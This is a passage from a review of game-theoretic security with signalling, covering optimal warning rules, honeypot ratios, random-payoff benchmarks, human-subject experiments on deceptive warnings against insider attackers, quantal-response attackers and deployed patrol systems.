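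With three nodes, $c_a=1/3$ and $c_d=3/2$, the best plan without signals makes the resource equally likely to be at each node. The attacker then gains nothing by striking, and the defender's only cost is 2/3 for moving the resource. With signals, she can leave it in place half the time and move it to each of the other nodes a quarter of the time. Half of the times she leaves it in place, she reveals that she has done so, and the attacker strikes successfully. This happens in a quarter of all plays. After any other signal, the three nodes are equally likely, so he does not strike. Her total cost is 5/8, made up of 1/4 from strikes and 3/8 from moving the resource. This is about 6% lower than without signals because she moves the resource less often.

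Signals help this defender only if $1/n\le c_a<1-\sqrt{1/(2c_d)}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Her cost with signals then simplifies to

$$1-\frac{1}{4c_d(1-c_a)^2}.$$

Feng and colleagues plot their formulas for two to eight nodes rather than sampling random games, so the plots only illustrate the theory. With four nodes and $c_d=1$, the condition holds only for $c_a$ between 0.25 and 0.29, and signals save less than 0.01. With $c_d=6$, signals help until $c_a$ reaches about 0.71. They put the largest saving at 0.3, but their formulas give 0.22, at $c_a=0.6$, where the cost falls from 0.96 to 0.74.

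Signals still help when moving the resource is extremely expensive, but the saving becomes small. With five nodes and $c_a=0.3$, the saving peaks at about 0.15 when $c_d$ is near 1.75 and falls to 0.03 at $c_d=10$.

The result depends on the quadratic moving cost. If the cost is instead proportional to $q$, the defender's cost under the best signals lies on a straight line between the costs of two plans that need no signals: hiding the resource well enough to deter every attack, and never moving it. One of these plans is therefore at least as good as any plan with signals, so signals cannot help, as Feng and colleagues also proved.

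### Honeypots without commitment

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical signalling game. The defender chooses how many honeypots (decoy nodes) to add and whether each looks busy or quiet, but she cannot commit to how often honeypots will look busy. Ordinary nodes are busy with a fixed probability γ. The attacker sees whether a node looks busy or quiet and decides whether to attack it.

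In their example, the defender loses 40 from an attack on a busy ordinary node and 20 from an attack on a quiet one. She gains 100 from an attack on a busy honeypot and 10 from an attack on a quiet one. Each honeypot costs her 5 to run and another 80 to keep busy. The attacker's payoff from an attack is the negative of the defender's, excluding her honeypot costs, minus a cost of 10 per attack.

Suppose half of the ordinary nodes are busy. Without honeypots, the attacker strikes every node and the defender loses 30 per ordinary node. If about 29% of all nodes are honeypots, the equilibrium loss falls to 17.9. The honeypots look busy 35% of the time, and the attacker strikes 80% of busy nodes and no quiet ones.

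Xu, Chen and colleagues simulated 100,000 rounds of fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the other's past behaviour. The strategies settled close to the equilibrium values after about 10,000 rounds. The simulated attacker knew the share of honeypots and the value of γ from the start, whereas a real attacker would also have to learn them.

The defender loses much more in this example because she cannot commit to a strategy. A busy honeypot is worth its cost of 80 only if attackers strike it at least 80% of the time, so in equilibrium they must also keep striking busy ordinary nodes. If the defender could commit to making honeypots busy just over 35% of the time, attacks on busy nodes would no longer be profitable. She would then lose about 12.8 per ordinary node, all from running the honeypots.

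The second simulated case, with γ = 0.85, contains an error. Xu, Chen and colleagues conclude that fewer honeypots are better once γ exceeds 0.79, so they use a share of about 18% and report a loss of 33.5. The 0.79 threshold comes from a general formula with missing terms. With the correct payoffs, the larger share of honeypots is better at every γ in this example. At γ = 0.85, a share of about 23.5% reduces the loss to 28.7. The simulation could not reveal the mistake because it tested only whether the players reached the predicted equilibrium, not whether a different share of honeypots would have been better for the defender.

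### Random payoffs and real maps

Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) show in *GUARD* that random payoffs can make commitment look too powerful. If all payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the attacker has one type, his best reply to each of the defender's actions gives her an independent random payoff. She can then commit to the action with the highest one. With *n* actions she expects at least $n/(n+1)$, or 0.91 for ten actions, without randomizing. With five equally common types, each action gives her an average of five random payoffs, and the best of ten such averages is only about 0.7. This helps explain why the defender's payoff in the experiments of Xu, Freeman and colleagues rose with the number of actions and fell with the number of types.

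Random security games have the same defect. In a game with 100 targets and one guard, the attacker's gains and the defender's losses might be drawn independently between 0 and 1, with a payoff of 0 for both players at a guarded target. Without the guard, the attacker goes to his favourite target and the defender loses 0.5 on average. She can make him indifferent between his 14 or so favourite targets by dividing the guard's time among them. If he breaks ties in her favour, he strikes the one that matters least to her, and she loses only about 0.07. A single guard would rarely achieve so much in practice, because attackers and defenders tend to value the same targets.

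Krever and colleagues built games from public data to avoid this problem. One game uses the tracked movements of six elephants in a national park in Cameroon, and another uses 23 hospitals, schools and other facilities in Manhattan's Chinatown. When a single patrol could cover several targets, the defender's payoff in the Chinatown game was −0.41, and her best plan mixed 14 deployments. In three types of randomized games, her average payoff was between −0.03 and −0.01, and her plan used fewer than two deployments on average. The Chinatown game took 838 seconds to solve, and the randomized games took between 1.6 and 542 seconds.

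In the elephant game, random payoff matrices raised the defender's payoff from −0.21 to −0.04, but randomizing only the targets' values lowered it to −0.25. In zero-sum games, iterative algorithms converged faster on the realistic instances than on random ones. An experiment with random payoffs can therefore make a problem look either easier or harder than it is. Even the realistic games use partly invented payoffs. In Chinatown, for example, a target's value comes from a formula based on the type of facility and the local population.

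Neither game includes signals. If random payoffs exaggerate what a defender can achieve by commitment alone, the tests by Xu, Freeman and colleagues may understate what signals add. Checking this would require running the comparison on realistic payoffs. *GraphChase* (2025), another recent benchmark, covers security games on urban networks.

### The graphs from the hardness proofs

Basilico and colleagues tested instances modelled on a hardness proof, but that proof is about patrol routes. None of these experiments uses the hidden-clique graphs of Dughmi and of Bhaskar and colleagues, the biclique instances, or Rubinstein's games, so the experiments provide no evidence about how hard those signalling problems are in practice.

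Such tests would be difficult to run at an informative size. Dughmi's version of the planted clique conjecture covers clique sizes between $\log^2 n$ and $\sqrt n$. Taken literally, this range is empty until the graph has more than 65,536 nodes, and therefore over two billion pairs of nodes. The biclique instances can be small, but at 100 nodes the proof's tolerance of $5\times10^{-17}$ is already lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic when payoffs are close to 1.

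A smaller experiment could still help judge heuristics. A researcher who plants the cliques already knows a good signalling scheme, and could measure how far a heuristic falls short of it on graphs where computing the true optimum is infeasible.

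## Experiments with human attackers and evidence from deployed systems

Like the simulations, the optimal warning rule assumes a perfectly rational attacker. It also assumes that he withdraws when a warning leaves him indifferent between attacking and withdrawing. A team of psychologists and computer scientists that included Tambe tested whether people withdraw then.

### The Insider Attack Game

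For *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Tambe and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each player acted as an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers, while two security analysts each watched one computer. The screen showed the reward and penalty for each computer and how often an analyst watched it. After choosing a computer, the player saw either a warning that an analyst was there or no warning, then attacked or withdrew for zero points. The game had four rounds of 25 trials, with new payoffs in each round. Players earned $1 plus two cents per point, up to a bonus of $4.50.

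For one computer in the first round, an attacker gained 9 points if an attack succeeded and lost 9 if it failed, and an analyst watched the computer 42% of the time. Without warnings, an attack earned an average of 0.58 × 9 − 0.42 × 9 = 1.44 points. Under the optimal rule, a true warning appeared on 42% of trials and a false one on another 42%, so attacking after a warning earned zero points on average. The remaining 16% of trials had no warning and no analyst.

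| Condition | Players | Share of trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% |
| Optimal warnings | 98 | 79.4% |
| Optimal warnings, with the share of false ones stated | 96 | 81.1% |

Players attacked after 70–75% of warnings, and equally often whether the warning was true or false. Telling them how many warnings were false made no significant difference. If they had withdrawn after every warning, they would have attacked on about 33% of trials.

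The warnings still helped the defender. Players attacked unwatched computers about 80% of the time, compared with about 98% without warnings. If she loses 1 for each successful attack, the warnings prevented a little under a fifth of her losses, whereas the theory predicted half.

Cranford and colleagues describe this as a departure from perfect rationality, but a player who cares only about average points has no reason to obey the warnings, because ignoring them all earns the same on average as obeying them all. Total points did not differ between the conditions. The experiment therefore shows that people do not break the tie in the defender's favour, but it does not show that they were making mistakes that lowered their scores. The high attack rate is still surprising, because even a slight dislike of risk would have been a reason to withdraw. The team ran the three conditions at different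 times, which makes the comparison weaker than one with random assignment.

### Choices from memory

The team explains the attacks with a model of how people learn from experience. A simulated player remembers the result of each trial. When a warning appears, he takes a weighted average of the results he remembers from earlier warned attacks, and attacks if the average is above zero. Apart from random noise, the weight of a memory is inversely proportional to the square root of its age, so a memory four times as old counts half as much.

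The simulated player also stores the payoff it expected before each attack. Suppose the player's first attack after a warning wins 9 points. The player then expects 9 from the second, but loses 9. Based on the two results alone, which average zero, the player would withdraw. If the expected 9 is also stored, the three memories average 3 (ignoring their ages), and the player attacks again. Cranford and colleagues call this a form of confirmation bias. Without stored expectations, the simulated players attacked only about half the time. With them, their attack rates were typically within about 4 percentage points of the human rates.

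This close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because the team modified the model after collecting the human data, as Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*. The model also accounts for average behaviour better than for the extremes. Almost half of the players attacked on more than 95% of trials, and later experiments suggest that many of them paid no attention to the warnings.

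### Fewer warnings

One remedy is to warn less often. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) proposed "two-way deception", in which the defender sometimes omits the warning when a guard is present and reduces false warnings in the same proportion. A warned attacker still breaks even, but a target without a warning may now be guarded.

Let $f$ be the share of guarded occasions on which the defender gives a warning, and $\chi(f)$ the probability that a warned player attacks. Cooney, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, show that if unwarned players always attack, her best choice maximizes

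$$f\,\bigl(1-\chi(f)\bigr).$$

Sending fewer warnings helps only if players obey them more often. For the 9-point computer, lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.75 would raise successful attacks from 16% of trials to 26.5% if everyone obeyed. If 72% of warned players attack at $f=1$, lowering $f$ to 0.75 helps only if fewer than about 63% of them attack at the new level.

Cooney and colleagues tested three such schemes in the Insider Attack Game. One used $f=0.75$ for every computer. The other two chose a different $f$ for each computer, using either a decision tree or a neural network trained on 17,786 earlier decisions by warned players. All three reduced the defender's total losses compared with the optimal rule, with differences significant at the 1% level. The neural-network scheme outperformed the optimal rule in every round, but the uniform scheme did worse than the optimal rule in the last round.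 A fourth scheme, which adjusted only the share of false warnings, increased the defender's losses. Cooney and colleagues attribute this to too many warnings, which players learned to ignore.

The size of these gains appears only in graphs. Cranford and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such algorithms "do not offer substantial improvement" over the optimal rule. The predictive models were also weak. In the first round, the neural network predicted an attack every time. Its estimated probabilities could still be useful, because designing a scheme requires knowing how attack rates change with the frequency of warnings, not what each player will do.

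Players who received no warning attacked more than 96% of the time in every condition, even when a guard might be present. This was reasonable because, with $f=0.75$, an unwarned attack on the 9-point computer was still worth about 3.9 points.

*Design of Dynamic and Personalized Deception* (Gonzalez, 2019) describes a simpler game in which players chose between two boxes, one of them guarded, and won 100 points or lost 50. Wording mattered here too, as a message that the box might be protected deterred more attacks than one that it might not be. These results were preliminary, with 100 players in each of three conditions.

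### Warnings adapted to each player

Another approach is to restore the trust of a player who has caught the defender bluffing. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues divided the game into blocks of ten trials. In each block, the defender either followed the optimal rule or gave only true warnings, depending on the player's responses so far. The model predicted a clear improvement. With 99 human players, attacks became less frequent, but the defender's losses fell only marginally because blocks with only true warnings left more unwatched computers without a warning.

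About 44% of the players attacked at least 95% of the time, even when almost all the warnings were true. When asked about their strategy, almost 23% of this group said they ignored the warnings, and about 10% said they always attacked. This was a mistake, because attacking after a true warning always loses points. These players could still finish ahead, though, because attacking regardless of the warning gained points on average.

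Cranford and colleagues also designed a scheme that predicts each player's next choice. The defender sends whichever message is more likely to provoke an attack if a guard is present, and whichever is more likely to prevent one if not. They tested this only in simulation, where it reduced the attack rate by an average of 2.7%. The scheme gives up much of the protection of randomized warnings because, for a given prediction, it sends one message when a guard is present and the other when no guard is. An attacker who worked out the prediction would therefore know which targets were safe to attack.

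People may also misread warnings. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, simulated this by hiding 30% of the scheduled warnings and adding warnings on 10% of the trials that should have had none. They adjusted the rate of false warnings so that a warned attack was still worth zero. For nearly all the computers, this amounts to two-way deception with $f=0.7$. The 101 players attacked less often than those in the earlier experiment. However, the instructions for these 101 players told them that a computer without a warning was always unwatched, which was no longer true. It is unclear from the paper whether the defender's losses fell. It reports "lower defender expected utility", but uses the same phrase elsewhere when attacks become less frequent.

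### Attackers who respond imperfectly

Models of imperfect choice offer a more general reason not to rely on ties. Under quantal response, a standard model of this kind, an attacker chooses target $j$ with probability

$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

where $U_j$ is his expected payoff from that target and $\lambda$ measures how reliably he chooses the better option. At $\lambda=0$ he chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a perfect best reply. Two equally good options always have equal probability, however large $\lambda$ is.

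*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to a defender who commits to a probability distribution over decoy placements. The main network had 16 nodes with real software flaws, including several copies of the same machines. The conventional plan left the attacker indifferent among five nodes and was based on the assumption that he would choose the one best for the defender. Her predicted payoff was −76.92, but the plan yielded about −77.4 against quantal attackers. Plans designed for quantal attackers did better by 0.03 to 0.49, even when designed with the wrong $\lambda$. With an older system for scoring the flaws, the conventional plan had a predicted payoff of −63.1 but yielded about −80.

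The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from separate runs with differently normalized payoffs. A percentage change in utility depends on the scale's zero point, so the absolute differences are more informative. They are small in the main game, where both plans put decoys on the same nodes with slightly different probabilities. The conventional plan did slightly better, by 0.12 to 0.24, against attackers who usually or always chose a single best target. Rahman and colleagues tested only simulated attackers.

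The results for quantal attackers differ from the standard theory in two ways. First, a defender can break a tie for a perfect best responder with a tiny change in her plan, but such a change barely affects a quantal attacker's choice. She has to make her preferred option better for him by an amount of order $1/\lambda$, which may greatly reduce her own payoff. Second, the most rational attacker is not always the most dangerous. In an eight-node network, the defender did worst against a moderately unreliable attacker, with $\lambda=0.5$.

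Quantal response predicts that half of all warned attackers will continue, since attacking and withdrawing are equally good. For the 9-point computer, attacks would then succeed on 37% of trials, instead of the 16% expected from perfect best responders who withdraw. Giving false warnings on 33% of trials instead of 42% would make a warned attack worth about −1.1 points. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier human experiments that typically put $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2. At $\lambda=2$, the lower rate of false warnings would reduce successful attacks to 28% of trials, but at $\lambda=0.5$ it would make almost no difference. Players in the Insider Attack Game attacked after well over half of the warnings, so random error alone does not explain their behaviour.

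Imperfect attackers can also be easier to deceive. *Game of Travesty* (2023) models an insider who misperceives the signals that distinguish decoys from real systems. In the model, the insider is worse at detecting decoys than a fully rational attacker, so the defender has more freedom to use them.

### Professional attackers and real intruders

Overlapping groups of researchers ran the experiments on warnings, using similar games and participants from the general public. Being caught at the 9-point computer cost a player 18 cents. A real attacker might lose his job or go to prison, and so may be easier to deter. Cranford and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers lack the expertise and motivation of professionals. The game may also have encouraged attacks by telling players that their goal was to steal data, and a player who obeyed every warning would have spent most of the game withdrawing.

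*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* describes a more realistic study with over 130 professional red teamers, who test an organization's security by attacking it. The study compared four conditions, varying whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were told about deception. Compared with the control group, attackers' behaviour changed most when decoys were present and participants were told about deception. This is good evidence that skilled attackers respond to information about deception. But participants received a general notice, not a warning with a known probability of being false, so the study does not test the theory's prediction about indifferent attackers.

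There is also some evidence from real intruders. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Maimon and others, which found that a warning banner on attacked computers had a "restrictive" deterrent effect, meaning that intruders limited their activity without giving it up. The banner was not part of a scheme of true and false warnings to which the defender had committed.

### Systems in use

Agencies have used security games mainly to decide where to send guards. The best-known systems are ARMOR, which randomizes police patrols at Los Angeles International Airport; a similar system for US air marshals; and PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols in American ports. Rahman and colleagues describe PROTECT as the first field use of quantal response in a security game, so at least one deployed system allows for attackers who do not always choose their best option.

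No agency appears to have deployed a committed signalling scheme by early December 2026. Fare inspection and wildlife protection, the theorists' usual examples, have used randomized patrols in practice, but the signs and drone lights that would sometimes give false warnings exist only in models. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) proposes a system that warns hospital employees in real time when they may be misusing patient files. It outperformed other game-theoretic methods on real audit data, but the evaluation assumed a perfectly rational attacker. If employees responded to warnings as the Mechanical Turk players did, many would continue despite them.

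Evidence that the deployed patrol systems reduce attacks is also thin in this literature. Cranford and colleagues write that research on security games "has greatly improved physical security systems", but they cite deployments without giving figures for losses before and after. Adoption shows that agencies found the schedules usable, not that the schedules prevent attacks. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) still calls the real-world capability of cyber deception techniques such as honeypots "questionable", particularly against human attackers.

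The effect on terrorism would be hard to measure even with good records, because an airport may go for years without an attack whatever its guards do, and there is rarely a comparable airport to serve as a control. Fare evasion is common enough to measure, and a transit authority could post warnings at randomly chosen stations and compare evasion there with evasion at the other stations. Cooney and colleagues call for tests with experts or in the field, and cite as a model an initial field study of security games on a transit system, published in 2014.
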